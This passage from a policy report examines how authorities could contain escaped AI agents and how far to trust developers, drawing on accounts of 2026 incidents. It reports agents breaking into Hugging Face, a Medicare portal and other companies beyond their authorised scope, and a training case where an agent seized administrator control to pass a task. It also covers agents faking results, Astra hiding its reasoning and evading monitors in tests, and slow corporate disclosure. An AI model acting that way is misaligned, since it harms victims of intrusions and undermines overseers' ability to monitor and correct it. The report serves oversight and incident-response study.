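A government that prepares to act alone should therefore expect a longer and less targeted shutdown than it would need with an honest developer's help. This is a reason to ask for that help, but the government still needs a plan that works if the developer refuses.

### Preparing to act alone

The defenders of 1988 had no such plan. At a meeting held a few days later by the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, participants concluded that defenders had stopped the worm so quickly almost entirely because Unix experts around the country knew one another. But when the MIT team rang Berkeley early on Friday to exchange their work, the person who answered wasn't sure whether the caller was the attacker. The MIT team offered a number that Berkeley could check in a public directory, but nobody rang back.

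The US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University soon afterwards, prompted by another break-in on 29 November. CERT gave people a place to report emergencies and could coordinate the response. Spafford welcomed it but pointed out that it covered only some of the internet's networks.

An equivalent for AI would need contacts at the large cloud and network companies who could verify a caller's identity at any hour. It would also need its own computers, a suitable model for reading logs, and legal authority to order a disconnection. It should also practise, and a government could learn a good deal from an exercise in which nobody at the developer answers calls.

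This capacity would be useful even when the developer answers, because the developer would lose more by refusing to help. Suppose that all 400 servers in the example belong to the developer. An authority that can disconnect them could tell the developer that it will lose ten servers if it hands over the records and all 400 if it doesn't. Most companies would hand over the records. If the authority could not disconnect any servers, the developer could hold out for favourable terms while its agent kept running.

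The threat to cut power works only if the developer believes it. If the same power line supplies a hospital, the developer can reasonably assume that the authority won't cut it. Backup power for the hospital would therefore make the threat more credible as well as protect the patients. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about deterring an AI that is considering a takeover. The argument is more convincing for companies, which certainly weigh what they could lose.

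The bargain gives the authority no leverage over a bankrupt developer, or over one whose model is already running on other people's machines. It could also delay reporting, since a company may wait if it expects to lose 400 servers as soon as it reports a problem. The authority could reduce that risk by promising to use the narrowest measures it can for developers that report early and open their records.

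## How much the developer knows that others do not

An authority that spares 390 servers in return for the developer's records does so to get information that it can't get elsewhere, or can't get in time. This is a good trade if the authority needs a list of the machines an agent is running on, but a worse one if it needs to know why the agent misbehaved, because the developer may not know either.

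A developer has at least six kinds of knowledge about its system, and some are much easier to replace than others. The estimates below are rough judgements for a case like July's, in which the model runs on its developer's machines and its agents attack someone else's.

| Kind of knowledge | Who else could get it, and how fast | First hour | First week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where copies are running | Cloud companies, for their own machines, within hours if they know what to look for. Nobody, for copies inside the developer | Essential | Essential | Useful for checking that none remain |
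| Stolen credentials and network layout | Each victim, for its own part, within days | Essential | Very useful | Little use |
| Logs and raw chains of thought | Victims have logs of their own systems. Only the developer has the chains of thought | Useful, if anyone can read them in time | Very useful | Essential |
| Training history | Nobody, unless the developer or its staff share it | Little use | Some use | Essential |
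| The model's known tendencies | Outside testers, at once if they have already studied the model, otherwise in weeks | Useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| How to stop or change the model | Whoever runs the machines can stop it in minutes. Changing it takes the weights and usually the developer's tools | Essential | Very useful | Essential if anyone wants to run it again |

### What responders need first

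In the first hour, responders mostly need facts about machines and passwords, and an engineer who knows the network is hard to replace. For example, many research jobs at OpenAI shared one set of credentials for the package server, so cancelling those credentials to stop one agent would have cut off many other jobs too.

There was also more than one way out of the network. In May, agents had reached Hugging Face through a web cache, a separate service that gave some research jobs controlled internet access, and had set up relays on Hugging Face's site. An outsider who had heard only about the package server might have closed it and assumed there was no other way out. On 20 July, OpenAI restricted connections to the cache as well.

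A developer could give an authority much of this information in advance, as a network map with shutdown instructions. The map would go out of date, but even an old one would save time.

The developer may also overlook information it already has. The agents began posting stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board on 10 July, so part of the list that responders needed was on OpenAI's server for more than a week before anyone at the company looked for it.

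### What testers can learn in advance

Outsiders can learn a model's tendencies before anything goes wrong, if the developer lets them test it. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. Astra wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to deceive the projects' developers. If Astra ever escaped, the institute could immediately tell software maintainers what to look for.

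OpenAI has the advantage of records of its staff using its models. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a monitoring model to flag misbehaviour. Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73, but Astra had more flags for searching for credentials. That would be a good reason to check passwords early in an incident involving Astra.

Outside testers often get access for only a short time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

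Outsiders probably had no information about the research model behind most of the July intrusion, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it and the company never meant to release it. Outside testing before release therefore doesn't help much with a system that escapes during development.

### Why training a model doesn't explain it

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually say what a particular line is for, but nobody at OpenAI wrote a line telling its agents to break into Hugging Face.

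Developers train a model by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts, and letting an automatic process adjust its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers choose the tasks and the scoring, but the resulting weights are an enormous set of unlabelled numbers.

The records of this process, which OpenAI searched after the intrusion, do show what the training rewarded. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time read noon on a certain date, but the site had no way of setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. The model was rewarded in cases like this, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

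OpenAI writes only that these rewards "may have contributed" to the break-in. Nobody can tell from the records what the model would have done without them. To find out, OpenAI would have to train another version without the rewards and give it the same tests, which would be slow and expensive.

Training history also leaves much of the variation between agents unexplained. Nearly all the agents in the intrusion ran on one of two models, yet some read the message board, decided the activity was unethical and refused to join.

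The agents' tasks are a better clue. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Responders could have used this in July to decide which runs to stop first, but OpenAI worked it out only during its investigation.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its activations, the values it computes while working on a task, and looking for patterns that go with particular concepts or behaviours. They can't yet turn the activations from a long task into a full account of why the model acted as it did. In September 2026 OpenAI still listed monitoring based on activations among the alternatives it was investigating, and admitted "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts would keep its models monitorable as they improve. OpenAI's explanation of the July intrusion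 is based on what the agents wrote and did.

### Astra's less informative reasoning

That makes the chain of thought the best available evidence of a model's reasons, and it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability (how well a monitoring system can detect its misbehaviour) is lower than Sol's. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost nothing, partly because it can do more of the work without writing it down.

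Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models problems with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about anything else. Astra answered correctly, but it wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, so an investigator reading that passage would learn nothing about how it found the answer.

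In one test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's services secretly while doing ordinary coding work. A monitor designed to flag almost anything suspicious, with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning, caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI's working system has to be more selective about alerting people, and Astra sometimes avoided the top priority rating that pages the security team, which could delay a response.

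Some of the results are reassuring. The worst findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in other tests Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol did.

Astra's actions, taken on their own, were also easier for a monitor to interpret than Sol's. In one test both models smuggled out confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them more clumsily. Victims can often see an agent's actions but not its reasoning, so the developer's logs will lose some of their advantage over the victim's if chains of thought keep getting less informative.

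OpenAI has Astra's whole training history but can't yet explain why the model has become so good at controlling its chain of thought, one of the most important changes in its behaviour. The company is still investigating, but it is fairly confident that it didn't cause the change by scoring the chain of thought directly during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause it either.

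Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts also feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

### Having the records and understanding them

The agents in July wrote down a great deal of their reasoning, but OpenAI's automated monitors weren't running on those tests. The company therefore had the agents' plans in its records during the intrusion but didn't know what they were.

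Reading the records afterwards was also difficult. OpenAI gave the outside researchers from METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Nobody could read that much in six days, so the researchers left most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time.

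These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that the team didn't believe Sol had deceived them but couldn't confirm it. The transcripts weren't entirely trustworthy either, since about 7 percent contained results that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments.

The researchers could easily misread even simple details. They at first took PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. Only on their third visit to OpenAI did they learn that it was an agent's name. Someone at OpenAI could perhaps have told them sooner, but OpenAI was still working out what had happened too.

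The outsiders got further than OpenAI in working out when each action had happened. The transcripts didn't show this, and OpenAI considered it infeasible to work out with the time and computing power available. During their second visit, Wijk and colleagues found a way to estimate the times. They still needed OpenAI's help to check the method, and the company retrieved the exact times of 20 actions for them to compare with their estimates.

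Neither the visitors nor OpenAI's own researchers could question the main model, because OpenAI had blocked their access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented them from rerunning the model to see whether it would do the same thing again.

Hugging Face had worked out much of what the agents did without seeing any of their chains of thought, so outsiders may need the developer less for learning what agents did than for learning why. Unfortunately, the agents' reasons are also what the developer knows least about.

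### The company and the people in it

What one team knows may not reach the company's leaders, as with OpenAI's message board, so a request to "the developer" may miss it.

The visiting researchers got around this problem by talking directly to nine OpenAI researchers. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they went along with each other's requests. OpenAI's report later gave much the same explanation for how the agents had started communicating. Responders who can talk to individual engineers may learn such things well before the company publishes them.

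Employees may also judge the same facts differently from their employer. OpenAI says it takes the fall in Astra's monitorability very seriously. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who was "deeply worried by the trend". Gizmodo notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

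Former employees may also know how the company trains and tests its models, what tools it has for stopping them, and whom to call. This knowledge can stay useful for months or years, although details about particular servers will go out of date quickly. Some former employees also follow the company closely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, publicly urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable, according to Fortune.

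Former staff would be most valuable if the developer had gone bankrupt or refused to cooperate. Confidentiality agreements might stop them from talking, so a government that wants their help should settle the legal position before an emergency.

### Measuring what the help is worth

The July intrusion can't show how much faster Hugging Face would have been with OpenAI's help from the start, or how OpenAI's machines would have fared in an outsider's hands. Timed exercises could give a better idea. Organisers would release an agent into a closed network that imitates a developer, a cloud company and a victim, after hiding extra copies and stolen passwords in it. Several outside teams would then try to contain the agent under different conditions:

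- with the developer's engineers on call and full access to its records
- with the records but no engineers
- with neither.

The organisers would time each team and count the harmless machines it shut down and the copies it missed. They could also withhold one kind of knowledge at a time or replace the current engineers with former ones. In some rounds they should leave a running copy out of the developer's records, because a real developer may overlook one.

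If teams with only the records did nearly as well as teams with engineers, governments should focus on getting the records quickly and training people to read them. If the engineers saved many hours, developers should have to keep some on call. If teams with neither records nor engineers did well, the developer's bargaining position would be much weaker than it looks.

An exercise like this need not endanger anyone. In the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, other models simulated all the responses to Astra's commands, so it couldn't reach a real network. But Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. An agent that recognises an exercise may behave differently from one that has escaped. Human hackers could play the agent in some rounds, though they would probably be much slower than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

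## Whether conflicted motives distort the developer's help

A timed exercise can show how much a developer's engineers know, but not how freely the company would let them share it in a real incident, when lawsuits would be likely and a share sale might be coming up. It is easy to identify what a developer stands to lose but much harder to find out whether this affected its actions.

### Conflict of interest and bad faith

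Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades because many doctors have financial ties to the companies whose drugs they prescribe. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. The National Academies' chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* builds on his work and adds that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. BP had the same conflict when it gave low figures for the oil flow and when it argued, correctly, for keeping the well closed.

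People with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged on their record. The National Academies reject this because outsiders usually can't establish someone's motives, and those who can judge a decision may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. OpenAI's on-call staff may have let the test run continue on 27 June because they misread the danger, or because they were reluctant to interrupt the research.

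The medical comparison is imperfect because a doctor already has a professional duty to put the patient first. A developer's managers also answer to investors, and it isn't obvious that they must put the victims of an escaped agent ahead of those investors. A law on AI emergencies would have to state that duty, as the US nuclear regulator's plan does for public safety.

A developer may also have two duties that clash, which the National Academies call a conflict of obligation. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts of its own incidents, described below, to protect the organisations its models had attacked. That is a good reason, but withholding them also spares Anthropic some embarrassment, and an outsider can't tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

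### What a developer stands to lose

A developer has at least six interests that could bend its decisions during an incident:

- Revenue and share sales could affect when it stops a system and how widely it shuts down, since a model with paying customers is expensive to withdraw. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, expected its handling of the intrusion to affect the opening price. Employees and executives stood to make millions or even billions of dollars.
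- Liability could affect what it writes down and discloses. Hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, and Forlini notes that the law is unclear on whether an agent's acts count as its developer's.
- Trade secrets could affect what it shows to responders. Raw chains of thought and training records are useful to investigators, but also to competitors.
- Rivalry could affect how long it stays stopped, because a company that pauses alone loses ground.
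- Reputation could affect when it speaks and which words it chooses.
- The cost of the model could affect whether it deletes the weights, and how many related models it treats as dangerous.

OpenAI faced a decision of the last kind in July, over the second unreleased model whose agents had taken over its package server. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI locked down the whole family of the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but it released Astra on 3 September. The difference in post-training is a reasonable technical argument for treating Astra separately. But a company with a flagship to launch would also have wanted to do so, and someone else should therefore have checked the decision.

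These interests don't all push towards secrecy or delay. Forlini reports that OpenAI won praise for its candour after its engineers described the intrusion at the Black Hat conference, so a company can improve its reputation by speaking openly. But she also reports that a former employee said his friends at OpenAI had gone quiet about the intrusion, and that the company had probably told them to. That explanation is one person's guess, but if he was right, responders would have found it harder to get information from individual engineers.

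### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

The best case for studying a developer's motives is one where only the developer knew what had happened. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was researching medical spending as part of a task. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

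OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email sent at 2:42 a.m. Australian time to an address for security tips from the public. It wrote that its model had found a way to run instructions on the server and had read internal files. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign that the model had accessed patient records.

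Nobody at the agency noticed the email for nearly 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, though OpenAI had made a delay more likely by writing to a public inbox.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected, but had since learned that it was better to tell them early, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that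 OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

Kwon's explanation is plausible. OpenAI was searching an enormous number of records, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But Services Australia didn't need to know why the agent had broken in to start fixing the flaw. For at least 29 days after OpenAI documented the break-in, the agency had no warning of a flaw that a hostile hacker could also have found.

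Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. This counts in the company's favour, since it volunteered something it could probably have kept secret. It also means that nobody outside the company could hurry it.

### The tests run by Irregular

Four laboratories had a similar problem with Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills. In its exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden information. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that some test environments had internet access by mistake and that models took offensive actions in the real world as a result.

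OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past evaluation runs, and it found break-ins at three organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model identified the company as real and continued. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third involved an internal research model, which stopped when it identified its target as real.

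Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website, as OpenAI (2026) reported in a separate post. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Irregular informed all the affected laboratories in late July. OpenAI's first announcement therefore helped uncover incidents at several other companies in just over a week.

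Meta and Google were slower to speak publicly. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, hours after the news site The Information reported it. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

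Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that Google defended its silence by saying that the break-ins had caused no damage and resembled a "bug bounty" programme. But companies with such programmes invite hackers to look for flaws, and these three had not invited Gemini. Google's claim that it notified the victims, reported in Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, is a better defence. A Google spokesperson also said that the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. If these claims are true, Google told the people who most needed to act, even though it did not tell the public.

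### Late discovery and late disclosure

In these cases, a developer may be slow to discover what its system did, and may then be slow to tell anyone.

| Case (all dates 2026) | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Developer told the victim | Public learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from the prime minister | Information Age, The Straits Times |
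| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, reaching two of the three | 30 July, from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and a website, in an Irregular test | Not published | 29 July, from Irregular | Date not published | 4 August, from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Meta and one company, in an Irregular test | Not published | Late July, from Irregular | Not published | 5 August, from The Information, then Meta | The Straits Times, ETV Bharat |
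| Google and three companies, in Irregular tests | May | Late July, from Irregular | Date not published | 18 September, from The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Yeni Şafak, Hindustan Times |

Discovery was slow almost everywhere. Anthropic's earliest evidence sat in its transcripts for about three months before staff started looking, and they then found all three incidents within two days. Poor monitoring is enough to explain the delays, but a company that would rather not know about an incident also has less reason to search for one. Hugging Face's chief executive told Forlini he was "not really sure" why any leading laboratory wouldn't watch its agents' logs constantly.

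Disclosure is a better test of motive because by then the company knows about the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected itself to the break-in there, but took about a month to tell Services Australia. In July, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had the address of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might soon have identified OpenAI anyway. Nobody in Australia suspected anything. This pattern fits a company that discloses quickly only when it expects to be found out, but it also fits one that told its first victim quickly and then fell behind as its review turned up dozens more.

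Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since it took three days, including a weekend, to contact victims who had noticed nothing. But it had only three organisations to call.

Public bodies can also be slow to report incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute detected unsanctioned activity in its own tests on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI says the institute didn't report it to the company until 3 August. The institute has a reputation to protect, but it doesn't sell shares. A delay of several days can therefore happen without a commercial motive, though a month's delay is harder to excuse.

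The two testing organisations differed more in what they published. The institute named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and committed to an independent review. Irregular gave no total, referring only to "several" cases and "a handful". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who complained that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post. He also objected to Irregular's claim that it had no evidence of a breach at any "customer", because its customers were the AI laboratories, not the companies their models had attacked. Irregular was still completing its audit, but a firm that wants to keep its clients has an obvious reason to prefer that wording.

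A prompt first announcement may also leave out a lot. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, three days after OpenAI's announcement, its former board member Helen Toner and its co-founder John Schulman were asking for far more detail. OpenAI published its full technical report 36 days after the announcement.

### Pauses and a dropped pledge

Laboratories also made some expensive decisions in 2026 that count against the idea that they always put money first. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and before it had confirmed any incidents. By early August OpenAI had used 3 million hours of specialised chip time to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Experts told Forlini that this chip time was worth between $4 million and $15 million. By October OpenAI's wider review was costing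 more than $500,000 a day.

OpenAI also paused some training. Axios reported in August that for two weeks the company had stopped training its latest models for deployment. In September an agent in a training run got past a network filter, and OpenAI paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models in response, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

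The shelved release is the most persuasive of these, because OpenAI's own tests had revealed the problem. But shelving it was probably also in OpenAI's commercial interest, because releasing a model that might break into customers' systems, just after two public scandals about that, could have cost far more than a delay. The pauses show that a developer's interests sometimes favour caution, but they can't show what the developer would do when its interests don't. OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause would begin and what it would cover.

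Anthropic had already made this dependence on competition explicit. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A public authority can't base its plans on a developer's willingness to stop if that willingness depends on how its rivals are doing, even if the policy can be defended on the grounds that a careful company achieves little by stopping when less careful rivals carry on.

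Halting an evaluation for a few weeks sets a developer back much less than halting development, so Anthropic's conduct in July is consistent with its policy in February. Responders can probably count on a developer to take reversible steps that set it back only a little, but they should be less confident that it will take steps that would let a rival overtake it.

### When lawyers run the investigation

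Even a company that wants to be open may investigate in a way that leaves it little to share. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. After a breach, a company therefore often has its lawyers hire the technical investigators, hoping to keep the findings out of court.

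Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often limit investigators' direct contact with the client's staff, restrict who may see their conclusions, and tell them not to recommend improvements. Some investigators write no full report. These precautions make sense in a lawsuit, but they may keep the findings from the engineers who have to fix the problem. In an AI emergency, they could also keep the findings from the official in command.

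OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among the experts it "retained to assist counsel". This arrangement is common and isn't evidence that OpenAI suppressed anything. OpenAI's long published account includes plenty of embarrassing detail, but readers can't know whether CrowdStrike reached conclusions that OpenAI left out of it, or whether anyone asked CrowdStrike not to write some of them down. METR and Redwood worked separately and published their own report, though with redactions.

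Privilege generally covers communications with lawyers, not facts, so an authority with the right powers could still demand the logs and question the engineers about what they saw. It should ask the developer to keep a plain factual record from the first hour, separate from its legal advice. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose a broader reform. Investigators' work would be confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired them, and in exchange companies would have to disclose specified technical facts. The confidentiality rule would remove one reason for putting lawyers in charge of the technical work.

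### Deleting the model or keeping it

A developer's motives are hardest to judge when it decides what to do with the model's weights. Deleting them prevents anyone from stealing or restarting the model, so it sounds responsible. But it also destroys evidence, because investigators can no longer rerun the model or test countermeasures on it.

OpenAI trained its research model to advance persistence and collaboration among agents, both of which are commercially valuable. Quarantining the model's weights preserved evidence for research, but it also let the company keep an expensive asset.

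A company worried about lawsuits might instead favor deletion and use safety as a convenient reason. Deletion would be risky for OpenAI because state attorneys general have asked it to preserve its records. Either choice could be self-serving, so a developer's choice is weak evidence of its motives.

One compromise would be to delete the working copies and keep a single encrypted one, with the key split between the developer and an outside body so that neither could run the model alone. Investigators could use this copy under supervision. Once they had finished, the developer would need the outside body's agreement to delete the model or put it back into use. This would preserve the evidence while removing most of the commercial benefit of keeping the model. The stored copy could still be stolen, so if the model were dangerous enough, it might be better to delete that copy too and lose the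 evidence.

### Blame, penalties and protection

If disclosure brings only lawsuits and bad headlines, companies may learn to keep quiet. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviewers look for the conditions that made an error possible rather than for someone to blame. This can help engineers speak frankly to one another, but it doesn't settle what the company owes the people its system harmed.

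The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether blame leads developers to hide incidents. OpenAI's disclosure in July brought official inquiries and weeks of bad publicity, yet Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days later and commended OpenAI for going first. Anthropic also had the advantage of going second, and listed several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Google stayed silent for weeks. In September, according to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting incidents and published six cases that it had not reported before.

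Suppose a developer discovers a break-in by its agent and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that anyone else will find out. Reporting it would cost $20 million in legal fees and lost sales. Hiding it would cost $100 million if it came out, so the expected cost of silence is $10 million, and a company that cared only about money would say nothing. The law could change that decision by protecting companies that report promptly, so that reporting cost less than $10 million. Alternatively, it could raise the cost of getting caught above $200 million, or raise the chance of discovery above 20 percent, for instance through outside audits.

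Protection works even when outsiders are unlikely to discover the incident, as in the Medicare case, but it should be narrow. Regulators could waive or reduce their own penalties for a company that reports within a day or two, but victims should still be able to claim compensation, or careless developers would pass their costs on to other people. Penalties for late reporting should also grow with the delay, because a single fixed fine would give a company that had already missed the deadline little reason to come forward.

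It is still uncertain how much difference protection would make. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government was considering. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has since strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A duty to report would at least stop a company from delaying a report because it wanted more facts.

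### What evidence would settle the question

OpenAI may already have the most useful evidence. For each of the 100 or more organisations it has informed, it could publish when the incident happened, when its staff recognised it, when it told the organisation, and whether the organisation had already noticed. The suspicion about the Medicare delay would be much weaker if victims who had noticed nothing waited no longer to be told than the others. If they consistently waited longer, even when OpenAI had few cases to handle, workload would be a poor explanation.

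That list would contain only incidents that OpenAI had found and chosen to report. To learn about the rest, an outside team would have to search a random sample of logs from several developers and count the undisclosed incidents.

OpenAI's internal messages from 12 August to 10 September could also show whether engineers spent those weeks working out what the agent had done, or had finished and were waiting for lawyers or executives to approve an email. The documents tabled in Canberra came from the government's side, so they can't show this. A parliamentary inquiry or a court might be able to obtain the messages, unless OpenAI could show that they were privileged.

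## How much discretion to give an expert with different aims

An authority facing an escaped AI agent has to decide how far to follow the developer's advice before an inquiry can establish the developer's motives. The developer knows more than the authority and probably wants a gentler response. Economists have a theory of decisions like this, in which an uninformed decision-maker (the principal) depends on an informed expert who wants something slightly different. The usual examples are a head office and a regional manager, or a legislature and its committee. The classic papers do not discuss AI, so applying their results to containment is this report's own inference. The numbers below show how an expert's knowledge trades off against its bias under simple assumptions, but nobody has measured a real developer's bias.

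### The basic calculation

Suppose that responses range in severity from 0, where someone cancels a single agent's passwords, to 1, where the developer shuts down a whole family of models and locks away the weights. Each incident calls for some response t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The developer knows t and the authority doesn't. If the actual response is s, the authority loses (s − t)², so doing too much is as bad as doing too little by the same amount, and doubling the error quadruples the loss.

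If an incident calls for a response of t, the developer would choose t − b, where b is its bias towards leniency, whatever the cause. For example, if b is 0.1, the developer would choose 0.5 for an incident that calls for 0.6. The authority knows b. The developer can also choose a response below 0, which is less than even the mildest incident needs.

If the authority decides alone, its best guess is 0.5, and its average loss over many incidents is 1/12, or about 0.0833. If it leaves everything to the developer, every response is too weak by exactly b, so the loss is b². When b is 0.1, the loss is 0.01, much lower than if the authority decides alone. When b is 0.3, the loss is 0.09, and the authority would do better to decide alone. The two options are equally good when b is about 0.29.

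### Advice that nobody can check

The authority could also ask for advice and then decide for itself. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the expert can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. If the authority believed whatever number the developer gave, the developer would report t − b. If the authority corrected for this by adding b, the developer would subtract more. Precise numbers therefore become uninformative, and the expert can credibly report only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

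With b at 0.1, the developer calls the incident "mild" if t is below 0.7 and "severe" if it is above. The authority responds to "mild" with 0.35 and to "severe" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer facing an incident of exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, halfway between those responses, so it is indifferent between them. In a worse incident it prefers 0.85, and in a milder one 0.35, so it has nothing to gain by lying. "Severe" covers a much narrower range than "mild", so the authority learns more when a lenient developer reports "severe" than when it reports "mild".

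In general, the loss with advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the number of messages the developer can credibly distinguish. N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Three messages are possible only if b is below 1/12. If b is 1/4 or more, only one message is possible, which is the same as no advice.

With b at 0.3, even a developer facing the worst possible incident wants a response of only 0.7. If it admitted how severe the incident was, the authority would respond at close to 1. Staying vague gets it a response of about 0.5, which is nearer to what it wants. The developer therefore never gives the warning, and the authority's expected loss is back to 0.0833.

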